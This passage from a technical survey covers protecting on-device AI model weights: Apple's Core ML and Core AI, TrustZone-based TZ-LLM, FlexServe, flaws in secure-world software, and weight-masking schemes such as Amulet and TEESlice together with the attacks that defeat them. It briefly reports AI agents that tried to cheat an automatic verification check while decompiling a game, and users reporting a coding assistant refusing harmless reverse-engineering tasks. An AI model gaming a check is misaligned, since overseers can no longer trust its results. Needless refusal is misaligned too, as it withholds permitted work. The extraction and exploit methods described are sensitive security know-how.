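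Apple's newer Core AI framework makes this step explicit. Blake Crosley's *Core AI* explains that the framework has one type for a model file as the developer delivers it and another for a model that is ready to run, and that Apple describes the conversion, known as specialization, as a demanding operation. A framework therefore has reason to do the conversion once and keep the result on disk for the next start. This is sensible for an unprotected model, but a readable copy of a protected model on disk defeats the purpose of the encryption, because it still contains the weights in rearranged form.

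Doing everything in memory means either repeating the conversion at each start or skipping it. The complaint fits skipping it, in which case Core ML may have fallen back on a slower method that needs no compiled model, or left the accelerators unused. It is unclear from the post which happened. The problem is not confined to Apple, since OpenVINO cannot read an ONNX model's separate weight file from memory.

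Accelerators also add to what a defence must protect, because the weights pass through drivers and memory that several parts of the chip share. Hiding the weights from other programs on the main processor is not enough. Designs that isolate a model in hardware must either include the accelerator or run the model much more slowly.

Compiling the model before it ships would remove part of the problem, and Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026) presents ahead-of-time compilation as a feature of Core AI. Apple announced this framework in June 2026 as the official successor to Core ML, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). The summary of Apple's session covers conversion, optimisation and compilation but does not mention encryption, so developers who depend on Core ML's encryption would need to check whether Core AI supports it before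 moving.

### How long obfuscation holds against AI agents

The secrecy of a Core ML key depends heavily on FairPlay's obfuscation, which makes analysis so tedious that people give up, a deterrent that is less effective against AI agents.

The clearest evidence comes from video games. Decompilation, which means reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program, used to take hobbyists years for many games. In October 2026, a website that tracked such projects closed its public index and leaderboard because AI had made the work so easy that the rankings meant little. Koebler (2026) reported the decision for 404 Media in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, the site's creator still saw a difference between guided agents and unguided ones, which produce code that compiles to the right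 result but does not read like a programmer's work.

Developer Maurice Heumann used up to 17 AI agents in parallel to rebuild the 2009 shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that after three months, the code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann estimated that the agents used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions and would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at list prices.

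The agents' first month of work was readable but wrong, and trying to repair it took longer than starting over would have. An automatic check that compiled each rebuilt function and compared it with the original helped them make progress, although they initially tried to cheat it. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* says such checks make games suitable because an agent that invents something can try again until the bytes match.

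The security company Intezer obtained similar results with ordinary software. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how Intezer's agents rebuilt the workplace chat program Slack well enough for the team to add a feature. Slack's client contained more than 500,000 functions, and its code was minified, meaning that a tool had stripped out the readable names and spacing. In a smaller test on malware, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to the rebuilt version. The rebuild of Finder, the Mac file manager, still has gaps. Intezer nevertheless recommends encryption and obfuscation tools to software companies because they make the agents' work harder.

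None of these projects attacked FairPlay or any other system that guards a model's key. Extending their results from games to copy protection is an inference, and some differences make it uncertain. Rebuilding an obfuscated function byte for byte yields source code that is just as obscure, but an attacker after a key has to understand the code. Progress is also harder to measure. A game that is 83% finished is visibly closer to completion than one at 50%, but a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. An attacker can still check intermediate steps by comparing a simplified version of a function with the original on the same inputs, and agents do well at that kind of task.

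Apple can also change FairPlay in an update, forcing an attacker to repeat part of the work. If a chip protects some of the secrets, an attacker cannot find them by reading the software.

AI companies may also slow attackers down. An engineering leader at Anthropic confirmed in Tom's Guide's *Claude rejects requests for AI video game clones* that the company added instructions to its coding tool that steer it away from recreating specific existing games. Users also report refusals of other reverse engineering, including harmless tasks such as analysing a Windows crash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. These limits apply only to models a company controls. *Reverse Engineer Anything* summarises Koebler (2026) as saying that the future of reverse engineering with AI lies in local and open-weight models, which run on the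 attacker's own computer.

Agents may help sooner with Pastuszak's method. Calling a model through its app doesn't require a key. An attacker only needs to understand how the app prepares inputs and reads outputs, and much of that code is less heavily protected than FairPlay. Intezer's agents worked out a comparable amount of detail about Slack. Obfuscation may still last long enough to protect a model that a newer version will replace within a year, but a company that expects its weights to stay valuable for several years should assume that the obfuscation will fail while they are still valuable.

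## TZ-LLM: a language model inside a phone's protected memory

Obfuscation protects weights only until someone works out what the code does. Most phones have memory that the owner's software cannot read, even if the owner understands how the system works. Arm's TrustZone provides this memory, mainly for small programs such as fingerprint checks. TZ-LLM, a prototype that Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in November 2025, runs an entire language model in it.

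### Two sides of one chip

With TrustZone, each processor core runs in either a normal or a secure state. In the normal state, it runs Android or another full operating system, along with the user's apps. In the secure state, it runs a much smaller operating system and a few programs that handle secrets. A core can switch states only through the secure monitor, a small piece of software with the highest privilege on the chip.

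The separation extends to memory. According to Arm's 2020 guide *Learn the architecture*, every memory request carries a signal that marks it as secure or non-secure. A circuit in front of the memory chips holds a list of the regions reserved for the secure side and blocks non-secure requests to them. Only secure-side software can change the list, and it can read both secure and non-secure memory.

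An owner with root access controls the kernel, the core of the normal operating system, which manages memory for all apps. But the kernel runs on the normal side, so the circuit also blocks its requests for secure memory. If a secure-side program decrypts the model into secure memory, the kind of memory search that Sun and colleagues used on Android will not find it.

The model's key needs equal protection. TZ-LLM encrypts it with a hardware-protected key that only the secure operating system can use. That system gives the decrypted model key only to the program that runs the model. Arm explains that chip makers can write a different random key into each chip during manufacture, so that breaking one device does not break the others.

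Phones already protect films in this way. *Trusty TEE*, Android's documentation for Google's secure operating system, describes how secure-side software decrypts protected content with device-specific keys, while the main system handles only the encrypted version. A language model is harder to protect because it needs gigabytes of memory and an AI accelerator.

### The cost of a cold start

TrustZone's memory circuit can typically protect only about eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Phones usually set aside a small stretch when they start, which is enough for keys and fingerprints. Setting aside 8 GB for a language model would take half the memory of a 16 GB phone. In *FlexServe*, a later design from the same university, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a 16 GB OnePlus 12 was using 8.83 GB immediately after starting.

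The alternative is to claim the memory when the user asks a question and return it afterwards. Wang and colleagues measured what this costs for Llama-3-8B in its one-byte form, with a prompt of 512 tokens:

| Step | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Start the software and prepare the model's description and vocabulary | 2.3 |
| Obtain 8 GB of unbroken memory | up to 4.2 |
| Read the file from flash storage | about 4.2 |
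| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 |
| Total before any computation | 11.6 |
| Process the prompt on the main processor | 164 |

The reading time is the total minus the other steps, and it is consistent with the test board's file-reading speed of roughly 2 GB per second. Obtaining the memory is slow because Linux first has to copy other programs' data, which is scattered across the stretch, elsewhere. Decryption takes only 8% of the 11.6 seconds, so a faster cipher would hardly shorten the wait.

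Processing the prompt takes far longer than everything else. Phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for AI calculations. The one on the test board processes Llama-3-8B's prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor, which would cut the time from 164 seconds to about 13. But phone makers assign the NPU to the normal side when the phone starts, because ordinary apps use it for tasks such as photo editing and text recognition.

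### Loading the weights in the order of use

TZ-LLM reduces the delay from loading weights by doing much of the loading during computation. A language model processes its layers in a fixed order, and each layer needs only its own weights and the results of earlier layers, so the software can always determine which weights to load next. In what Wang and colleagues call pipelined restoration, the phone computes one layer while it obtains memory for the following layers, reads their weights and decrypts them.

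By a rough calculation, preparing each layer while the NPU computes the previous one would cut the time to process a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B from about 22.4 seconds to about 13.4 seconds. If the measured times divide evenly among the model's 32 layers, each layer takes about 0.29 seconds to prepare and about 0.41 seconds to compute. When the steps overlap, only the first layer's preparation adds to the computation time.

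The real gain is smaller because the main processor has to decrypt weights, move other programs' data and do part of the model's computation. TZ-LLM runs computation first whenever it is ready, and otherwise runs the preparation step the model will need soonest. It also splits memory allocation and decryption into small pieces so that computation can interrupt them. With these rules, the time to first token (the wait between sending a prompt and getting the first piece of the answer) came within about 10% of the theoretical minimum for any schedule. Overlapping the steps cut that wait by up to 40.6%.

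Short prompts benefit less because loading the weights takes longer than the computation. With 32 tokens, the NPU needs less than a second for all 32 layers, while reading 8 GB takes about four seconds. To shorten this wait, TZ-LLM can keep the weights of the earliest layers in secure memory after an answer, then load the later ones while it computes. When other apps need memory, it frees the last layers first, which also keeps the protected memory contiguous.

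Wang and colleagues also avoid the extra copies that increased memory use in Verma's Android code and in *CryptoTensors*. The normal operating system reads the encrypted weights directly into newly allocated memory, which it can still access. The secure side then adds that memory to its protected region and decrypts the weights in place.

Starting the software takes another 2.3 seconds. TZ-LLM avoids most of this delay by saving a snapshot of the prepared state and restoring it for each request.

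### Sharing the accelerator

One way to let both sides use the NPU is to give each a complete driver (the software that operates the hardware) and switch between them. On the test board, each switch takes 32 milliseconds because the driver has to set up the hardware again. The existing driver and the parts of Linux it depends on also total more than 60,000 lines of code, and every line added to the secure side could contain a flaw that exposes the weights.

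Wang and colleagues split the driver instead. The large driver on the normal side keeps control of power, clock speed and the queue of jobs. A small driver of about 1,000 lines on the secure side only launches secure jobs and registers when they finish. A secure job runs as follows:

1. The program running the model prepares the job in secure memory, and the small driver places an empty stand-in in the normal queue.
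2. When the stand-in's turn comes, the large driver hands over the NPU.
3. The small driver blocks the normal side from the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish.
4. It gives the NPU access to secure memory, checks that the job is the right one and has not already run, and launches it.
5. When the job finishes, it withdraws the access and returns the NPU.

The order of these steps protects the weights. If the small driver opened secure memory while an earlier job from the normal side was still running, that job could copy the weights out.

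When an object-detection or image-classification app shared the NPU with the model, TrustZone slowed the app by at most 3.8% and the model by at most 3.0%, on top of the slowdown from sharing itself.

### Results on a development board

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, 16 GB of RAM and an SSD. The board ran OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, and llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The four models stored each weight in one byte and ranged from TinyLlama at 1.0 GB to Llama-3-8B at 7.9 GB. Three sets of realistic prompts covered conversations, chat summaries and operating a phone's screen.

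| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple secure version: cold start, main processor only | 76.1% to 90.9% lower | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| Unprotected version that loads from flash | 5.2% to 28.3% higher | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

The 5.2% to 28.3% figures are averages across prompts. On 128-token prompts, TZ-LLM took up to 55.3% longer than the unprotected version. This length is the worst case because the main processor has to fit memory allocation, decryption and its share of the computation into a short time. With a shorter prompt, the phone decrypts while it waits for the flash storage, and with a longer one, it decrypts while it waits for the NPU.

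The unprotected version in the table also loads its weights from flash for every request. Compared with a model that stays in RAM, TZ-LLM's overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times on the short conversation prompts and up to 8.5 times in the fixed-length tests. Few phones could spare 8 GB permanently, so the comparison with flash loading is fairer for Llama-3-8B. A phone could well keep a 1 GB model in RAM, though, and the user would then notice TZ-LLM's overhead. Keeping part of the model in secure memory between requests reduces this overhead.

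The protection also slows other apps, but only while the phone is collecting memory. Scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, fell by up to 6.7% during that phase and hardly changed once the model was producing its answer.

### Claiming memory page by page

FlexServe, designed by Wu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TZ-LLM, doesn't need an unbroken block of memory. Processors that support virtual machines have a second set of address tables, which a small supervising program can use to withdraw individual pages of memory from the normal operating system. The pages can be anywhere in memory, so no data has to be moved. With 8 GB of memory already in use, FlexServe claimed another 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for the standard method.

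Wang and colleagues had considered this technique and rejected it. While active, the extra tables slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. They also do not stop devices that access memory without going through the processor. Wu and colleagues handle such devices through the devices' own address tables. To limit the slowdown, which they measured at 2.46% on average, they switch the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the phone must wipe all protected memory before switching the protection off, so the next request needs a full reload.

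FlexServe's speed advantage depends on how full the memory is. It produced the first token on average 1.87 times, and at most 3.05 times, as fast as a TrustZone version with overlapped loading and NPU support, but the two were almost equally fast on an otherwise empty device. That TrustZone version resembles TZ-LLM but is different software, so the tests do not directly compare FlexServe with TZ-LLM.

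Wu and colleagues also found that decrypting the weights while the model computes slows the computation, from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds for a 128-token prompt, because both tasks compete for the processor and for access to memory. Some phone chips contain circuits that decrypt data as it is read from storage, which would remove this competition. The test board had no such circuits, so the researchers simulated them and estimated that they would reduce the time to first token by 16%.

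### What the owner would have to break

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the protection. TZ-LLM's trusted components include the chip, the NPU, the secure monitor, the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and llama.cpp. TZ-LLM also relies on secure boot, which checks a chain of signatures at start-up and should stop an attacker from replacing any of this software.

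The list leaves out the normal operating system, all apps and the other programs on the secure side. Wu and colleagues put the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code. The secure operating system in TZ-LLM had 17,000 lines, and Wang and colleagues added only 112. The main security argument for the design is that 17,000 lines are much easier to check than 40 million.

Llama.cpp is the weak spot in that argument. It is a large program that was not written for secure use, and the phone's owner chooses the prompts it processes. Anyone who used a flaw to take control of it could read the weights directly. The isolation between secure-side programs would still protect the phone's payment keys, but not the model.

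The model also depends on the normal side for memory, files, processor time and scheduling on the NPU. A hostile operating system could answer these requests falsely, for example by offering memory at the wrong address or rerunning old jobs. TZ-LLM therefore checks addresses, file contents and job numbers before using them.

The decrypted weights are stored in memory chips outside the processor. Arm warns that an attacker can read or change data there more easily than inside the processor. TrustZone does not encrypt that memory, so Wang and colleagues leave defense against physical attacks to future hardware.

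Wang and colleagues also exclude side channels, because they say countermeasures are known. Their design adds two by exposing the size of each block of weights and the duration of each NPU job to the normal side. These reveal the model's structure, which matters little if the architecture is public, but not its weights. They also say they know of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through a side channel. That is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone has yet protected such a model well enough that an attacker would need a side channel.

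### Flaws in secure-side software

TrustZone's hardware separation is only useful if the software on the secure side is sound, and that software has a poor record. Beniamini (2017), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, compared the two main secure operating systems on Android phones, from Qualcomm and Trustonic, and found that both lagged behind modern operating systems in their defences.

Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied 207 bug reports on secure-side software from 2013 to mid-2018. Of the 124 with an official severity score, 53 (43%) were critical, compared with about 15% for Linux over the same period. The comparison is rough because companies differ in what they report, and Qualcomm's high number of reports may reflect diligence. But the researchers also examined the software itself and found that basic protections, such as placing programs at random addresses, were mostly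 missing or badly done. One attack they describe used a flaw in Widevine, the program that protects films, as the first step in taking control of Qualcomm's secure operating system.

Updates do not always remove these flaws. When a phone maker fixes a secure-side program, the old version still carries a valid signature, so an attacker with root access may be able to load it and use the old flaw. Chips can prevent this with a counter that only moves forward, which lets the phone reject outdated versions. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) collected 35,541 secure-side programs from 1,330 firmware images (copies of phones' system software) and found severe gaps in this protection across the industry. They broke into two secure operating systems on fully updated phones.

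The same researchers found a weakness in the standard that most secure-side programs follow. These programs receive values from the normal side, each either a plain number or a reference to memory, and under the standard the programmer must check which kind each one is. If the programmer forgets, the program may treat an attacker's number as a memory address. In *GlobalConfusion*, Busch and colleagues checked 14,777 programs and found 14 previously unreported critical flaws of this type.

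A flaw in another secure-side program would not by itself expose TZ-LLM's weights, because the secure operating system keeps programs apart. An attacker would also need a flaw in that operating system or in the secure monitor. 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp presented such a chain of flaws on Xiaomi phones in *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress. They started from root access, as a model thief would, and used old, flawed programs that the phones still accepted. They gained the highest privilege on the chip, which lets an attacker read all secure memory.

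Two cases from 2026 concern the steps before Android starts, which secure boot is supposed to protect. *This Android vulnerability can break your lock screen in under 60 seconds* (Arntz, 2026) describes a flaw in certain MediaTek chips that reportedly affects about one in four Android phones. Over a USB cable, researchers obtained the root keys for the phone's disk encryption and decrypted its storage. Trustonic, whose secure operating system runs on those phones, told Android Authority that its software was not at fault, since the same version has no such problem on other companies' chips. MediaTek has released a fix, but users get it only if their phone's maker passes it on. Such a flaw might also expose a model's key, depending on how the phone derives that key.

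The other case is harder to fix. According to Pipeline, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a flaw in the boot code built into several Qualcomm chips. Manufacturers put this code in read-only memory so that attackers cannot change it, but this also prevents updates from repairing it. The chips named are too old and weak to run an 8 GB model, although Pipeline notes that others may have the same flaw.

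Every phone holds the same weights, so an attacker can steal them by breaking into the least secure phone the model's maker supports. The maker could refuse to send the model to phones with known security flaws, but it would then lose customers with cheaper or older devices.

### Who may install secure-side programs

A company that wanted to use TZ-LLM for its own app would also need the phone maker's permission. The secure side runs only programs that the vendor has signed, even if the owner has unlocked and rooted the phone. 0ddc0de and colleagues explain that "trusted" means the phone's owner does not get to run code on the secure side.

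This restriction protects the weights, since owners who could add their own secure-side programs could reach them much more easily, but it also shuts out app developers. In Google's Trusty, a single party develops all the programs and packages them with the operating system, and Android's documentation rules out third-party programs. OP-TEE, an open-source secure operating system that many device makers build on, originally required all programs to be signed with the same key. Its maintainers later added support for several signers (Wiklander, 2024, *Subkeys in OP-TEE part I*), but the device maker still decides which ones to approve.

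Besides a signature, TZ-LLM requires changes to the secure operating system, the Linux kernel and the NPU driver. Only a company that controls the phone's software could make these changes. The design therefore suits phone makers such as Apple, Google, Samsung and Huawei, which ship their own AI features. An independent company with a valuable model would have to negotiate with each phone maker.

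No phone maker appears to sell a phone that protects a language model this way. Wu and colleagues write that existing mobile devices always assign the NPU to the normal side. If so, a model on the secure side of any current phone would have to run on the main processor, where a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds.

The closest commercial product comes from Thistle, a security company for embedded devices such as cameras and industrial controllers. Its software decrypts the model on the secure side, so the key stays there, but then puts the readable weights in a buffer on the normal side. A kernel module lets only programs with a valid signature access that buffer. Because the weights are on the normal side, the model can use any accelerator without a special driver. Thistle acknowledges that an attacker with sufficient privileges can bypass the signature check unless the device's maker has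 locked down the whole system, so the product suits a sealed appliance better than a phone whose owner can obtain root access. Thistle also describes using AES-256 in counter mode with no authentication tag, so another part of the system has to detect altered weights.

### Protected virtual machines

Virtual machines could open protected memory to more developers. A virtual machine acts as a separate computer with its own operating system, so a model company could supply all the software without changing the phone's secure side. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs a model and its accelerator driver in a virtual machine that Android cannot read. Wu and colleagues object that each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and slows the phone even when nobody is using the model. The protection also depends on the hypervisor, the part of the phone's software that manages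 virtual machines, which could have flaws.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) moves this protection into hardware. It adds a third kind of protected space, called a realm, which neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read. Realms have no fixed size limit, and other companies can use them. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model company would deliver its weights to a realm. The phone starts a realm with publicly available software, and its firmware signs a statement about what is running there, a step called attestation. The company checks the statement and only then sends the weights over an encrypted connection. The company does not need the phone maker to sign its program, but it does have to trust the chip and the firmware.

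Abdollahi and colleagues found that splitting an AI assistant across several realms added less than 5.15% overhead compared with running it as ordinary separate programs. They measured this on a development board that imitates CCA, because no chips with CCA were on sale yet, so the figure is approximate. Like TZ-LLM, their design does not defend against physical attacks or side channels.

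## Computing on masked weights: Amulet and earlier schemes

A company whose model must run on devices customers already own can't rely on TZ-LLM, which needs a phone maker's cooperation, or on Arm's realms, which need chips that nobody sells yet. Graphics chips (GPUs) with a built-in TEE are mostly recent Nvidia server models, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Running the whole model on the main processor inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023).

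Some researchers therefore use the fast, unprotected GPU without giving it the true weights. The TEE disguises, or masks, the weights before sending them to the GPU. The GPU does the heavy multiplication on the masked weights, and the TEE converts the masked result into the true one.

### A masked layer with four weights

The following example illustrates the principle but is not any product's actual method. A layer has four weights in a matrix W, and the TEE keeps two secret matrices, A and B. Multiplying by a matrix's inverse undoes multiplication by that matrix.

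| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W, the true weights | 3, −2 | 1, 2 |
| A, secret | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Inverse of A, secret | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |
| B, secret | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Inverse of B, secret | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A·W·B, which the GPU receives | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

For the input x = (5, 4), the computation runs as follows:

1. The TEE multiplies x by the inverse of B and sends the GPU the result, (6, −1).
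2. The GPU multiplies this by the masked weights: 5 × 6 + 3 × (−1) = 27 and 4 × 6 + 4 × (−1) = 20.
3. The TEE multiplies (27, 20) by the inverse of A: 27 − 20 = 7 and −27 + 2 × 20 = 13.

The true weights give the same answer, since 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7 and 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. B and its inverse cancel in the GPU's multiplication, leaving A·W·x, and the TEE then removes A.

In this form the scheme saves no work, because the TEE multiplies by a full matrix twice for each multiplication that the GPU does. One fix is to use masks that take almost no computation to remove, such as ones that only shuffle and scale the columns of W. Another is to keep the masks on from one layer to the next, so that the TEE works only at the beginning and the end. Most earlier schemes used simple masks or protected only part of the model, while Amulet keeps the masks on between layers.

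### Filling the gaps from a public model

Zhang and colleagues tested five of the earlier schemes against an attacker with one extra resource. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most weights only a little. The attacker can download the same public model and proceed in three steps:

1. Work out the private model's architecture and choose a public model that matches it.
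2. Copy the weights exposed on the GPU into the public model, which keeps its own weights wherever the TEE hides the private ones. If the scheme disguises the exposed weights, use the public model to decode them first.
3. Ask the protected model to label a few images, fewer than 1% of the number it was trained on, and train the copy on the answers.

For the image model ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, the results were:

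| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers, with the others scaled | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers, with the others shuffled and transformed | 78.5% |
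| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.4% |

Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, an attacker's copies were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as those the attacker could make when the TEE held the whole model. The ratio was also 4.28 without any protection. ShadowNet did no better than having no protection, and the researchers recovered 95% of its disguised weights. ShadowNet's designers included Sun, Sun and Lu, who had earlier extracted encrypted models from Android apps.

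The fourfold gap depends partly on the small number of questions. An owner who asks a fully protected model many more questions will get a better copy of it, so the gap should shrink.

Hiding more of the model can protect it, but usually only if the TEE does most of the computation. For the four schemes with an adjustable share, the TEE had to do on average 82% to 95% of the computation before the model was as hard to steal as when it was entirely inside the TEE. The necessary share also varied unpredictably, from 37% to 100% with DarkneTZ, so a developer couldn't know a safe setting without running the attack.

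### Why shuffling and scaling fail

A column of weights is a vector with a length and a direction. Scaling a column changes its length and shuffling the columns changes its position in the matrix, but neither changes its direction.

Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning turns the first into (3.1, 3.9). The TEE doubles this column to (6.2, 7.8) and moves it to another position. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The exposed column's similarity is 0.9996 with (3, 4) and 0.03 with (4, −3), so the attacker can tell which public column it came from. Shrinking it to the length of (3, 4) gives about (3.11, 3.91), very close to the private weights. A few labelled answers help correct the remaining error in the lengths.

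*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, used this method against five schemes and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret column to each of them before shuffling. Its designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography.

Liu and colleagues found that this argument ran in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is at least as hard to break as a known problem is to solve, a designer must prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the problem. ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their scheme in notation similar to the known problem's.

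The scheme also failed in practice. Since the same secret column is mixed into the whole matrix, a standard calculation can find its direction and remove it. Liu and colleagues then matched at least 99.92% of the columns to the public model without querying the protected model. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Using more secret columns made the copies less accurate but gave the TEE more to compute. Even with 512 secret columns, 99.98% of the matrix's columns were still identifiable.

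Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, traced the problem to a whole family of schemes. They wrote the weight masking of seven published designs as special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π

In the formula, S changes a few individual weights, L adds multiples of a few secret columns, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. The attacks covered five of the designs and the full formula, on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The resulting copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the true weights. Fine-tuning the public model on the same small amount of data, without the masked weights, gave 62.5%.

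Changing the masks regularly can weaken the protection. An attacker who records several differently masked versions of the same weights can compare them and cancel the parts that change, much as they could with two files encrypted under the same key and starting value.

Zhou and colleagues propose masks that also blend pairs of columns and rows. Their attack on these masks did no better on average than fine-tuning the public model alone. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new masks, and they do not claim general security.

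### TEESlice: private weights in small slices

Zhang and colleagues say the problem is that developers fine-tune the whole model on private data, leaving traces of that data in every layer, before deciding which part to hide. Their own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training.

The public model, whose weights anyone can download, stays unchanged and runs on the GPU. The developer adds pieces called slices between its layers and trains only these on the private data. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies. Training starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The TEE holds the remaining slices.

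The TEE hides the values that pass between the slices and the public layers by adding a random number to each before sending it to the GPU. If a public weight is 3, the true value 5 and the random number 20, the GPU computes 3 × 25 = 75. The TEE then subtracts 3 × 20 = 60, which it computed in advance, and gets 15. It can also check the GPU's arithmetic with a random test that takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

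On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, the stolen copy reached only 10.9% accuracy. Over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as those made when the whole model was in the TEE, compared with 3.76 times for the best earlier scheme. *TEESlice* (2024), an extended version of the paper, reports 1.32 and 3.85. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and keeping the whole model in the TEE.

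TEESlice lost 0.34% of accuracy on average compared with the private models it replaced, excluding AlexNet, an older and weaker model on which TEESlice mostly improved accuracy. On a desktop PC, ResNet-18 ran about 6 to 8 times as fast with TEESlice as it did entirely inside the TEE, but 4 to 6 times slower than on the GPU without protection.

The developer has to train the model in this form from the start, so TEESlice can't protect a model that is already finished. TEESlice also needs a suitable public model to build on, and a company that trained its own model from scratch has no public part to leave on the GPU. However, attackers would also lack a public model to compare that company's model with.

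### Amulet's construction

*Amulet*, released in December 2025 by researchers at Wuhan University and two other universities, masks a finished model without retraining it. Unlike the example with four weights, it writes inputs as rows, so the weights stand on the right. For layer i, the TEE draws random matrices P, Qᵢ₋₁ and Qᵢ with entries between −1 and 1. The GPU works with

X̃ = P · X · Qᵢ₋₁ and W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · Wᵢ · Qᵢ

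where X is the layer's input and Wᵢ its weights. Multiplying the two gives P · X · Wᵢ · Qᵢ, because Qᵢ₋₁ and its inverse cancel. The next layer's masked weights begin with the inverse of Qᵢ, so this result is already in the right form. The TEE does not have to unmask anything between layers.

Before the first use, the TEE passes attestation and receives the key from the maker's server. It then decrypts the model, masks it and puts the masked version in ordinary memory. Each request then takes two exchanges with the TEE, however large the model is:

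1. The app passes the input to the TEE, which subtracts a random matrix T, applies the masks and returns the result.
2. The GPU runs the whole network and adds a prepared correction after the first layer to cancel T.
3. The app passes the masked output to the TEE, which unmasks it and returns only the final answer, such as a label.

The TEE draws a new T and a new P for each request because the device owner chooses the inputs and could otherwise learn from how their masked versions change. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that reuses a fixed set of noise vectors to hide its inputs. The attacker recovers the scheme's secret shuffles layer by layer until they have all the weights.

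Activation functions, which sit between the matrix multiplications, need separate treatment. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it would give the wrong result on a masked mixture of several numbers. Before applying it, the GPU multiplies the masked values by matrices that the TEE prepared in advance. These replace the mixing with a shuffle and multiply each value by random positive factors. ReLU still works on such values because ReLU(r·x) = r·ReLU(x) for any positive r. The GPU then restores the original masks. These steps take four extra matrix multiplications per activation layer and cause much of the slowdown.

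### How far the security proof reaches

Amulet offers a proof that the mutual information between the weights and everything the device's owner can observe is zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the masked model would reveal nothing about the weights even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. AES does not give this guarantee. The proof assumes that the TEE keeps its secrets and that the masks are independent and uniformly random. It does not cover side channels or training a copy on the model's answers.

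The central step in the proof is that any weight matrix could have produced a given masked matrix with some choice of masks, but some weight matrices are more likely than others. If a layer had a single weight w, its masked value would be w × s / q, with s and q drawn at random between −1 and 1. The masked value is larger than 10 (ignoring its sign) 95% of the time if w is 100, but only 0.05% of the time if w is 0.01. A large masked value is therefore strong evidence of a large weight. This leak is probably harmless, since an attacker with the public base model already knows roughly how large the weights are.

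The activation functions look like a bigger problem. The older language models BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU that gives wrong results on scaled values. Amulet avoids this by fixing one of the random factors at 1, which leaves the layer's true intermediate values in the GPU's memory, shuffled and mixed with decoys.

The GPU also computes the true attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, with only the order of the tokens shuffled. If the prompt is a single token, there is nothing to shuffle. Both kinds of value depend on the weights, so the device's owner learns something about them. The theorem on activation functions does not account for the shuffled values, and none of the three theorems covers attention scores.

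These gaps do not amount to an attack. Rebuilding the weights from shuffled values may be very hard, and Amulet changes the shuffles with each request. There seems to be no published attack on Amulet, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it. Its masks blend whole rows and columns, which defeats the comparison of directions that broke the simpler schemes. But ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument, and that argument held for about a year. A company with a valuable model would be wise to wait for outside cryptographers to examine Amulet before using it.

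### Speed, accuracy and storage

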